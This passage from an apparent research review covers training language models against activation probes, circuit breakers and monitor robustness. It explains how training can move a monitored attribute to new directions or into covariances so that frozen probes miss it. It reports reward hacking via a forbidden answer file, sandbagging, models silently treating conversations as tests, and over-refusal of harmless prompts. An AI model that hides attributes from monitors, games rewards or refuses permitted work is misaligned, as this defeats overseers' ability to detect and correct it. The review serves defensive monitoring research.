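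### Training with probes as the only signal

Libon and colleagues tested whether probes alone could make a model safer or more honest, without example refusals or ratings of its text. For harmfulness, they started with two models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation, and Llama 3 8B Instruct after abliteration, a procedure that removes a model's refusal direction.

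At each step, the model generates replies to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts. A detector scores the activation of every reply token at layer 19, and training adjusts the adapter to move the scores to the harmless side. The only other term in the loss is the KL penalty. The detector is either a single linear probe or a group of 16 probes on nonlinear features that flags a token if any one probe does. The detector is trained on 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies written in advance.

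The argument from neural collapse applies only loosely here, because this loss trains the model to put all its replies on the harmless side of a boundary rather than to separate two classes.

With a frozen detector, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models continued to comply. The activations for harmful and harmless text had moved together across the fixed boundary and could still be separated. Palit and colleagues found the same kind of shift after fine-tuning. The results changed when Libon and colleagues kept training the detector on the current model's activations after every step.

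The table shows each model's harmfulness on 40 new requests and its percentage accuracy on three benchmarks. A judge model scored harmfulness from 0 to 1. The table includes direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, for comparison.

| Model and training | Harmfulness | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, before training | 0.73 | 56 | 39 | 45 |
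| Frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 54 | 44 | 45 |
| Updated linear probe | 0.06 | 53 | 43 | 39 |
| Updated group of 16 probes | 0.01 | 53 | 37 | 44 |
| DPO, 750 pairs | 0.15 | 53 | 36 | 46 |
| Llama 3 8B abliterated, before training | 0.76 | 61 | 50 | 58 |
| Frozen linear probe | 0.53 | 60 | 54 | 52 |
| Updated linear probe | 0.22 | 62 | 50 | 51 |
| Updated group of 16 probes | 0.05 | 62 | 56 | 51 |
| DPO, 750 pairs | 0.52 | 60 | 47 | 53 |

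Training with updated probes removed most of the harmful compliance, and no benchmark score fell by more than seven points. On Mistral, DPO lowered the MMLU score by as much as probe training did, so the drop doesn't seem specific to training on activations. Probe training also gave a better trade-off on Mistral than adding a steering vector at the same layer, at every amount of data tested.

#### How the selection rule limits the reported loss

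The small losses partly reflect how Libon and colleagues chose the checkpoints. They divided each benchmark score by the starting model's score and averaged the three ratios. From each run, they took the least harmful checkpoint whose average was at least 95%. The table therefore can't show an average loss above 5%, even if other checkpoints lost more. It does show that the training can produce a much less harmful model within that limit.

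An average can also hide a loss in one ability. For Llama with 16 probes, IFEval fell by 12% of its starting value and GSM8K rose by 12%, so the average was just above 100%. The rise is probably chance, because training on harmfulness would not obviously teach arithmetic.

The tests used only 285 questions for MMLU and 100 each for GSM8K and IFEval. The standard error of a single score is about 3 points on MMLU and 5 on the others, so most of the changes in the table could be noise. The most consistent change is a drop of 4 to 9 points on IFEval, which appeared in all six probe-trained Llama checkpoints, including two whose detectors Libon and colleagues retrained from scratch after every step. But all six drops were measured on the same questions and against the same baseline, the abliterated model's score of 58. That score may have been high by chance, since the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct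 scores 52, about the same as the trained models.

The test included only five MMLU questions per subject, so it would be very unlikely to reveal any damage from training to knowledge of chemistry or computer security, the subjects closest to many harmful requests.

#### Honesty

Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, to be more honest, using 30 training steps and probes on 16 layers. They tested it on 100 questions from MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with a single linear probe, 70% with a group of nonlinear probes and 75% with a group of linear ones. They report that average performance on MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval stayed close to its level before training.

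The same 95% rule applies here. The run with the highest honesty score has results only up to step 24, while the others continue to step 30. In the harmfulness experiments, Libon and colleagues stopped tracking a run once its average utility fell below 80%. If they did the same here, longer training against this detector reduced utility much more than the selected checkpoint suggests.

#### What the models said instead

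The models trained on honesty gave coherent answers. When asked to write an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, Qwen invented whistleblowers before training but objected afterward that the premise was false. The models trained on harmfulness gave stranger answers and almost never refused outright. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, explaining that a "bomb" is a delicious dish. Others appeared to comply but gave no usable content, or produced broken text, which was especially common in Mistral.

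A probe loss doesn't specify what a good answer looks like, and the KL penalty covers only ordinary prompts, so neither term discourages broken text in response to a harmful request. This matters for other knowledge if the model mistakes a harmless prompt for a harmful one. On 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, which are worded to resemble harmful requests, the trained models refused at most 6%. But XSTest counts refusals, and these models seldom refuse, so an irrelevant answer to a harmless question might have counted as a success.

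The harmful knowledge remained in the weights. Fine-tuning one of the Llama models on 400 harmless conversations raised its harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.83, while the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at about 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. Libon and colleagues suggest that further training may override the adapter's small update, but they didn't test this. A small update would also explain why so little else changed.

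### Moving harmful activations away from where they were

Circuit breakers dispense with the probe. Zou and colleagues collect activations from harmful replies and train the model so that the new activation h′ no longer points in the same direction as the old one, h. The loss is

max(0, cos(h, h′))

which reaches zero when the two are at right angles. The penalty for changing activations on retained text has no weight at the start of training and grows until, at the end, it counts as much as the loss on harmful text.

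Llama 3 8B Instruct's average score on six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, fell from 68.8 to 68.3 after training, while Mistral 7B's stayed at 65.4. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of 10, Llama went from 8.05 to 8.00. When Zou and colleagues removed examples of refusals from the retained text, the model resisted attacks better but became less capable.

Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, go further toward deliberate collapse. For each harmful reply, their triplet loss is

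max(0, distance to the average harmful activation − distance to the old activation + margin)

Training gathers harmful activations together and moves them away from their old positions. A corresponding loss term keeps harmless activations near their old positions and far from the harmful average, and a KL penalty limits changes to the model's output on harmless prompts. The collapse of harmful activations is intentional because it should stop the model from giving detailed answers to different harmful requests.

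The comparison on Llama 3 8B Instruct also includes RepBend, another method that draws harmful activations together. One version of the triplet method trains on harmful activations produced by an attack on the model. Scores are percentages, and TruthfulQA appears in both its written and multiple-choice forms.

| Training | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA, written | TruthfulQA, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
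| None | 63.7 | 75.4 | 46.4 | 36.2 |
| Circuit breakers | 63.6 | 75.4 | 48.2 | 37.0 |
| RepBend | 60.3 | 49.1 | 2.1 | 41.0 |
| Triplet | 63.9 | 74.3 | 45.7 | 40.8 |
| Triplet with attacks | 63.4 | 74.9 | 44.6 | 43.0 |

The triplet method barely changed general performance, even though it explicitly separates the two classes and collapses one of them. So separating classes doesn't have to damage a model's other knowledge when other terms in the loss hold harmless activations in place.

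RepBend did serious damage, most of which didn't show up on multiple-choice tests. The MMLU score fell by 3.5 points and the multiple-choice TruthfulQA score rose, but the GSM8K score fell by 26 points and the TruthfulQA score for written answers fell to almost zero. Simko and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the defense objective. Drawing harmful activations together can't be the whole explanation, because the triplet method also does that.

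A more likely cause is that RepBend rewards distance without limit. Simko and colleagues note that its distance terms can diverge and that training needs careful stopping rules. The other two methods stop rewarding distance past a certain point. This explanation fits the finding that hinge loss and cross-entropy performed similarly, since cross-entropy's reward for distance also fades. But Simko and colleagues used a RepBend model that another team had trained, so its data and settings may also have contributed.

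#### Harmless requests on the wrong side

Collapse within the harmful class causes collateral loss when the model places a harmless request in that class. The model may know how to answer, but the user gets a refusal or nonsense. Zou and colleagues found that refusals rose modestly on WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral.

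The result was much worse on harder prompts. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a brief outside evaluation, found that refusals of harmless prompts rose from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a test for unnecessary refusals. WildChat would miss most such errors because few ordinary conversations are near the boundary between harmful and harmless. XSTest would also have been too easy, because Zou and colleagues had included it in the retained text.

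Drawing the boundary between harmful and harmless activations more precisely can avoid much of this damage. *X-Boundary* (2025) explicitly separates harmful activations from harmless ones that resemble them. On Llama 3 8B, it resisted one kind of multi-turn attack as well as circuit breakers did, and its average rate of unnecessary refusals was about 20 percentage points lower.

The choice of harmless training data matters in ordinary safety fine-tuning too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that training on harmful prompts together with Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, caused many unnecessary refusals. Replacing Alpaca with harmless requests built around the innocent parts of the harmful prompts caused far fewer, even with much less data. Retained text seems to work best when it covers the cases that training is most likely to disturb.

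A separate monitor can also block harmful replies without changing the model's weights. Zou and colleagues trained a small neural network to stop any reply that looked harmful based on Llama's activations. They set its threshold so that it refused as many harmless WildChat prompts as the circuit-breaker model did. Across five settings, harmful requests succeeded 6.8% of the time with the monitor and 3.1% with circuit breakers, down from 32.6% for the original model. The monitor can't damage the model's knowledge, but its test was easier because the attackers didn't know about it.

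### When many prompts have the same answer

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse by example, and the examples are repetitive. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this repetitiveness using entropy, which is lower when word choice is less varied. Replies in one safety dataset had an entropy of 9.18 bits per token, compared with 12.05 for general instructions. This is equivalent to choosing from a vocabulary about a seventh of the size.

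Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 100,000 examples and varied the proportion that were about safety. As that proportion rose, the variance of the activations became concentrated in a few directions. In safety-tuned models, the disruption was clearest 40% to 60% of the way through the layers. The reported rate of false refusals on XSTest also rose, from 63% with no safety data to 74% with 10% safety data, 84% with 40% and 97% with 100%.

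This resembles what the collapse argument predicts. If thousands of different prompts all have "I'm sorry, but I can't help" as the right answer, the loss does little to keep their representations apart. The training signal here came entirely from text, so narrower activations can also be a problem for methods that don't train on activations directly.

The trend in these rates is more informative than their levels, because 63% is surprisingly high for a model trained without any safety data, and Liu and colleagues use an unusual measure, the precision of rejecting harmless prompts. The total also stayed at 100,000 examples, so every added safety example replaced a general one. The model may have refused more partly because it had seen fewer ordinary requests answered.

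Liu and colleagues found stronger evidence that the concentration matters by penalizing concentrated variance in the middle layers. The penalty reduced false refusals by more than 35 percentage points, while the model still refused 98% of unsafe prompts and its scores on MMLU and GSM8K stayed the same or improved. However, the penalty could have worked another way, such as by making it harder for the model to memorize stock phrases.

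### Building a projection into the model

The methods so far could in principle leave all 4,096 dimensions in use. In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) deliberately removed some. They wanted to protect models from attackers who use steering vectors to switch off refusal, and argued that such vectors should be harder to find in fewer dimensions.

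Teo and colleagues' first design multiplies the queries and keys in one attention head of every layer by a random matrix that maps them to K dimensions. Random projections of this kind approximately preserve the dot products that determine attention. The error is typically around 1/√K of the product of the two vectors' lengths, or about an eighth when K is 64. They then fine-tuned the model to match the original.

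The resulting model worked well only on text similar to the fine-tuning data. It performed close to the original on The Pile, a large collection of general text, and on Alpaca. But it couldn't answer many prompts that asked for database queries, summaries of conversations or solutions to GSM8K problems. Teo and colleagues suggest that the projection may have compressed the model's knowledge too far. Another possibility is that the information survived, but training had adjusted the other weights to compensate for the projection's errors only on familiar kinds of text. Testing only on Alpaca would not have revealed the loss.

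To avoid this problem, Teo and colleagues' second design inserts a single bottleneck between two neighboring layers. They expected one projection to lose less than a projection in every layer. The bottleneck maps every activation down to K dimensions and back up, and fine-tuning uses helpful answers to harmless prompts as well as refusals. But the bottleneck acts on the whole residual stream at every token position, so any knowledge that later layers need has to fit through those K dimensions.

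## What does this mean for monitors that read a model's activations?

A monitor that reads a copy of the activations can't damage the model's knowledge. The score leaves out whatever the monitor's projection discards, but the model still has that information. The score is reliable only while the model represents the monitored attribute roughly as it did when the developer fitted the probe, and later training can change that representation.

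### What a single score leaves out

A linear probe reduces an activation to one number. In a deception monitor, that number measures deception, not harm, so the monitor will not flag a reply that honestly explains how to make a poison. The number also reflects deception only as the training data labeled it. If every lie in those data is role-played, the probe learns whatever separates role-played lies from the honest replies in the same data, and this may not separate other lies from other honest replies.

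In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on activations from Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters) and tested them on four datasets with different kinds of lie. The table shows AUROC at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. The quadratic probe also uses products of pairs of activation coordinates.

| Kind of lie | Linear probe | Quadratic probe | Probe trained on the same kind of lie |
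|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself | 0.84 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Hiding that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to questions about hazardous topics | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

Besides their training data, the probes in the last column had the advantage of reading the activations after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?" But a probe that read the same activations and was trained on the original examples scored only 0.12 to 0.55. The activations contained the information, but the probe learned the wrong direction from those examples.

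Reversing the scores would turn the AUROC of 0.13 into 0.87. Perhaps a false denial of dangerous knowledge resembles an ordinary refusal, which the probe had learned to treat as honest. But nobody would know to reverse the scores without labeled examples of this kind of lie.

### Fewer dimensions can help or hurt

The two-coordinate example shows why a probe that is optimal on its training data can transfer badly. The sufficient projection, u = x1 − 0.6·x2, is more accurate than x1 alone because subtracting 0.6·x2 cancels noise that the two coordinates share. Suppose that in new data their covariance within each class is −0.6 instead of 0.6. The subtraction then adds noise, which raises the variance of u from 0.64 to 2.08 and lowers its accuracy from 89% to 76%, while a probe that uses only x1 stays at 84%. But if a new kind of dishonesty shows up only in x2, the x1 probe can't detect it.

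Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found that probes can detect deception much better in new settings when they use fewer dimensions of the activations. They trained probes on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on two insider-trading scenarios and on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). They took the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most and searched for the subset that transferred best. On average, 8 to 15 directions were enough. Using a subset instead of the full activation raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929 on one insider-trading test and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. On the other insider-trading test, the full-activation probe already scored too high to improve much.

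The search used labeled examples from the new datasets, so it shows that good subspaces exist but not that a developer could find them in advance. Choosing the same number of directions by variance did much worse on the two harder tests. Choosing the directions that the original probe weighted most heavily did about as well as using the full activation, presumably because those weights had caused the problem. Yoo and Skapars also tried the directions that a probe trained on the new data weighted most heavily. Even with those directions, refitting the weights on role-played deception produced a probe that did worse than chance on sandbagging.

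Results were better when a language model read the training examples at the two extremes of each direction and rated how general the contrast seemed. With the 19 top-rated directions, AUROC reached 0.881 on insider trading, recovering 78% of the possible gain, but only 0.662 on sandbagging, recovering 25%.

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) chose the directions a probe could use without drawing on its training data. They had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions in the voice of characters such as a whistleblower and a spin doctor, averaged the activations for each character, and kept the three directions along which the characters differed most. Across ten datasets of deception and sycophancy, probes that used only these three coordinates transferred better between most pairs than probes that used the full activation.

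Some results got worse, mainly when the training and test examples came from the same dataset or when transfer was already strong. Such losses are expected from discarding cues that work in only one dataset. The sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, with good transfer within each group and poor transfer between them. "Sycophancy" may therefore cover more than one attribute, and a monitor trained on one group could miss much of the sycophancy in the other.

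### Changing what a model expresses or what it relies on

When a developer uses a probe during training, the training may change the representation that the probe reads. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examined this in image and language models. The paper distinguishes how strongly a model expresses an attribute from how much it relies on that attribute. A model expresses an attribute when the attribute is present in its output or activations, and relies on it when changing the attribute would change the model's decision. A program that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender without relying on it, and a model that refuses harmful requests has to rely on a representation of harm without expressing harm in its replies.

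To reduce reliance, they pick a layer and a unit direction v for the attribute, usually the difference in means. Let s(h) be the model's decision score as a function of the activation h at that layer. The simplest penalty is

(∇s(h) · v)²

which is zero when a small movement along v leaves the score unchanged. The activation may still contain the attribute. Another version also multiplies by the activation's own component along v:

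[(∇s(h) · v)(h · v)]²

Training can bring this penalty to zero in two ways. Later layers can stop using the component, or earlier layers can stop producing it.

To make the model express an attribute less, they lower the reward for generated text when a probe detects that attribute. In one comparison, they instead include the probe's score directly in the loss, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* did.

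#### What happened to task performance

The image task was to tell landbirds from waterbirds after training on photographs in which every waterbird had a water background and every landbird had a land background. An ordinarily trained model scored only 51.6% on its worst combination of bird and background. Penalizing reliance at the last layer raised this score to between 93% and 97.7%.

In language models, the methods also mostly preserved performance. Preference training made OLMo 3 7B more sycophantic, but adding a reliance penalty prevented this and kept nearly all of the gain on six benchmarks. In a set of number puzzles, Qwen3.5 9B could earn full reward by opening a forbidden file that contained the answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts in which it did so from about 15% to 100%. With a probe-based penalty, the model almost stopped cheating and solved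 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly.

The side effects were clearer in the harmfulness results. Training reduced harmfulness from about 0.7 to 0.01 in both Mistral 7B and the abliterated Llama 3 8B. Average benchmark performance was 98% of the starting value for Mistral and 104% for Llama. But Mistral answered only 67% of harmless XSTest prompts, down from 91%, and Llama answered 81%, down from 89%. Fel and colleagues had not used these prompts to select checkpoints. As with circuit breakers, most of the collateral loss did not show up in the benchmarks.

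#### Five levels of monitoring

"The attribute is still detectable" can mean several things, depending on how much of the original monitor someone may replace. Fel and colleagues define five levels:

| Level | Monitor |
|---|---|
| 1 | The original linear probe, unchanged |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer |
| 4 | A probe at another layer of the same model |
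| 5 | A different model that reads the input or output |

If level 1 fails and level 2 works, the attribute has moved but can still be read linearly. If level 2 fails and level 3 works, the information is still at that layer in a nonlinear form. Success at level 5 is not evidence about the activations, because a separate model may recognize the behavior from the text alone.

### Where the attribute goes

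#### Another direction

When the penalty stayed on the original background direction, the image model gradually learned to encode the background along a new one. The penalty covered only one direction, and training still rewarded any information that helped predict the bird labels, including the background. In their main experiments, Fel and colleagues recomputed the direction every 100 steps so that the penalty followed the change.

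Their analysis of a small linear model shows why this movement can cause collateral loss. Suppose a projection removes the direction that encodes an unwanted feature, and training continues with the projection in place. The next layer makes its prediction by reading the remaining activation along a direction that wanted features already use. Training then writes the unwanted feature back along that same direction, so removing the new encoding can also remove wanted information.

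In a small artificial network, the best achievable accuracy without the unwanted feature was 65%. When the experimenters let the feature return and then erased its new direction, accuracy fell to about 50%. Erasing the same feature twice can therefore do more damage than erasing it once, even if each erasure removes only one direction.

#### Out of the layer

The penalty that includes h · v sometimes removed information about the background from the image model's last layer. The average activations for land and water backgrounds merged within each type of bird, and even a refitted nonlinear probe could not detect the background. In those cases, a monitor for the background would have to read an earlier layer or the image itself. The simpler penalty left the original probe's AUROC near 1.0 at the same layer, so a developer who wants the model to ignore an attribute but keep it detectable should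 prefer that penalty.

#### Into the covariances

The third outcome appeared when Fel and colleagues applied LEACE after block 9 of DINOv2, an image model with 384-dimensional activations, and kept training all its weights. The table shows how well different probes could then detect the background at that block:

| Probe at block 9 | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original linear probe | 0.44 |
| Refitted linear probe | 0.59 |
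| Original and refitted nonlinear probes | Above 0.98 |

LEACE made the average activation the same for both backgrounds, which is all it guarantees. The covariances still had different orientations, and the nonlinear probes could detect that difference. Someone who checked only linear probes would wrongly conclude that information about the background was nearly gone.

Suppose two coordinates, a and b, are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8 for water backgrounds and −0.8 for land. The class means are identical, and every linear score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. But a and b usually have the same sign for water and opposite signs for land, so the sign of their product identifies the background about 80% of the time.

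This is the case that SIR misses and SAVE catches, because only the covariances differ.

In DINOv2, both linear probes worked again within two layers. Later layers can turn a difference in covariance back into a difference in means. For instance, a layer that can compute absolute values can produce

|a + b| − |a − b|

which is positive when a and b have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. Its average is therefore higher for water than for land, and a linear probe can read it. The model's later layers can use it too, so LEACE had hidden the background from linear readers at one layer without removing it from the computation.

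Repeatedly refitting the erasure doesn't necessarily solve this. In the artificial network, frequent refitting kept a linear probe nearly useless for predicting the unwanted feature, but a nonlinear probe predicted it almost perfectly, and the model continued to use the feature.

### Do the same changes occur in language models?

So far, evidence from language models mainly suggests that the attribute moves to another direction. The table compares the original probe with a refitted linear one. Sycophancy and harmfulness scores are AUROC, and cheating scores are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on each of the two classes.

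| What training reduced | How training used the attribute | Original probe before | Original probe after | Refitted linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Reliance penalty | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Cheating | Score in the loss | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Cheating | Score in the reward | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmfulness | Score in the loss | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
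| Harmfulness | Score in the reward | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | – |

The original probe degraded most when its score was part of the loss. Training can then lower the score by changing the activations for the same text. If the score affects only the reward, training changes how likely the model is to write that text, and any change in the probe's reading is a side effect. A developer who wants to keep a monitor working should therefore avoid using its score directly in the loss.

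Refitted probes still worked, as newly fitted probes did in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. On harmfulness, a nonlinear probe's AUROC was only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than a refitted linear probe's. The gap was about the same in a model trained without any penalty on harm, so these runs give little sign of an attribute hidden in the covariances.

Switching layers did not restore the original probes' accuracy. The training loss acted on layer 19, but the original probes became less accurate from about layer 6 onward. After 400 updates, Mistral's original layer-19 probe had an AUROC of 0.30, while refitted linear probes reached 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers.

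The angle between old and new directions isn't a reliable warning sign either. In one Mistral run, the difference-in-means direction for harmfulness turned by about 50 degrees, yet the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84. A probe's direction depends on the other variation in the activations as well as the difference in means, so the probe can still separate the classes after the difference in means has turned.

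These results are less reassuring than the refitted column suggests. The trained model read the test texts but hadn't written them. The cheating texts came from the model before training, and the harmfulness texts came from an existing dataset. A probe that recognizes old examples of cheating may miss a new kind that appears only after training. The harmfulness runs also used only one random seed per setting. Fel and colleagues say that monitoring at the scale of the most advanced models remains an open question.

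### Good rankings with a bad threshold

A working monitor needs a threshold, and AUROC doesn't depend on where that is. Suppose harmless prompts have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, harmful ones have mean 3 and the same spread, and both are normally distributed. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts. Now suppose an update to the model adds the same amount to every score:

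| Change in every score | AUROC | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 37% |
| 0 | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| +1 | 0.98 | 9% | 95% |

The ranking is the same in every row, but the downward shift halves detection and the upward shift produces nine times as many false alarms.

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested frozen probes on six language models after fine-tuning had removed the models' refusals. Across 72 tests, the probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.750 to 0.995. But at the original threshold, accuracy was at most 60% in 49 of those tests, and it was lower when the scores had moved further.

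The probes' high AUROC in this experiment is also weaker evidence than it seems, because some of their success may have come from vocabulary. A classifier that saw only which words each prompt contained reached an AUROC of 0.834 to 0.846.

Ordinary updates can cause the same problem. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept the same thresholds across 16 public model updates. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset as well, which made 18 comparisons. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of them and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of these eleven cases.

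Developers can bring the false-alarm rate back to its target without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing the threshold that 1% of them exceed. In the nine comparisons of Shire and Kim's first phase, this brought the average rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. The stored set has to be fairly large, because with 1,000 prompts only ten exceed the threshold, and the standard error of the rate is about 0.3 percentage points.

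After an update, a monitor can miss more harmful prompts than before even if its threshold is reset to restore the false-alarm rate. In the example above, suppose the update reduces the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts from three standard deviations to two. AUROC falls only from 0.98 to 0.92, but with the threshold reset to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the monitor catches 37% of harmful ones instead of 75%. Lee and colleagues also reset thresholds using harmless prompts alone. Accuracy then ranged from 45% to 97%, on a test where calling every prompt harmful would score 67%. A developer therefore also needs labeled harmful examples, at least to check how many the monitor still catches.

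### Keeping a monitor useful

A monitor should stay outside the forward path and read a copy of the full activation, so that a developer can add a probe for another attribute later. It also helps to store labeled prompts and replies for each attribute that matters, instead of only the scores. After an update, the developer can run the stored text through the new model, refit the probe, and set its threshold on examples that weren't used in the refit.

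The work an update requires depends partly on its type. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze linear probes for four attributes in two small models and then updated the models in 12 ways. Quantization, which stores the weights with less precision, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of tests. Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters did so in 43% to 54% of tests.

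Shire and Kim found much smaller changes in AUROC, possibly because they report the layer selected for each probe, while Duan counts six layers equally. Public releases may also disturb a representation differently from narrow fine-tuning. Either way, the threshold still needs checking after an update, even if the AUROC is good.

Duan's results also show why developers should test monitors for attributes that the training didn't target. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests for private information, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. The refusal monitor stayed comparatively stable after fine-tuning on refusals, so a developer who checked only that monitor could miss that another had failed. The privacy monitors started weaker, with a median AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.99 for refusal, which may have made them more fragile.

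Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss. Another repair, which needs only unlabeled prompts, keeps the old probe and learns a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 failing probes in one of Duan's tests, but a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or exceeded 0.70. The old threshold still needs resetting after this repair, because when Shire and Kim used a similar map, one common way of fitting it left the false-alarm rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases.

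A nonlinear probe can detect attributes that remain only in the covariances, so it is a useful addition to a linear probe but shouldn't replace it. A full quadratic probe on a 4,096-dimensional activation has about 8.4 million distinct quadratic terms, so it needs a lot of data or strong restrictions on its weights. Its extra flexibility also can't make up for training examples of the wrong kind. In the tests by Moustafa and colleagues, the quadratic probe averaged an AUROC of 0.42 across kinds of lie and depths, below the linear probe's 0.47.

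Some newer monitors don't require anyone to choose a single attribute in advance. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes represented a conversation as a test without writing this in its output.

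Such a reader can describe things that nobody thought to label, but its output is still a summary. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, so a description can omit a detail that matters for safety if that detail contributes little to the reconstruction error.

Demand for monitors that read activations is growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic has become more concerned about relying on models' written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey says this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect activations directly. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring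 techniques are still poorly understood.
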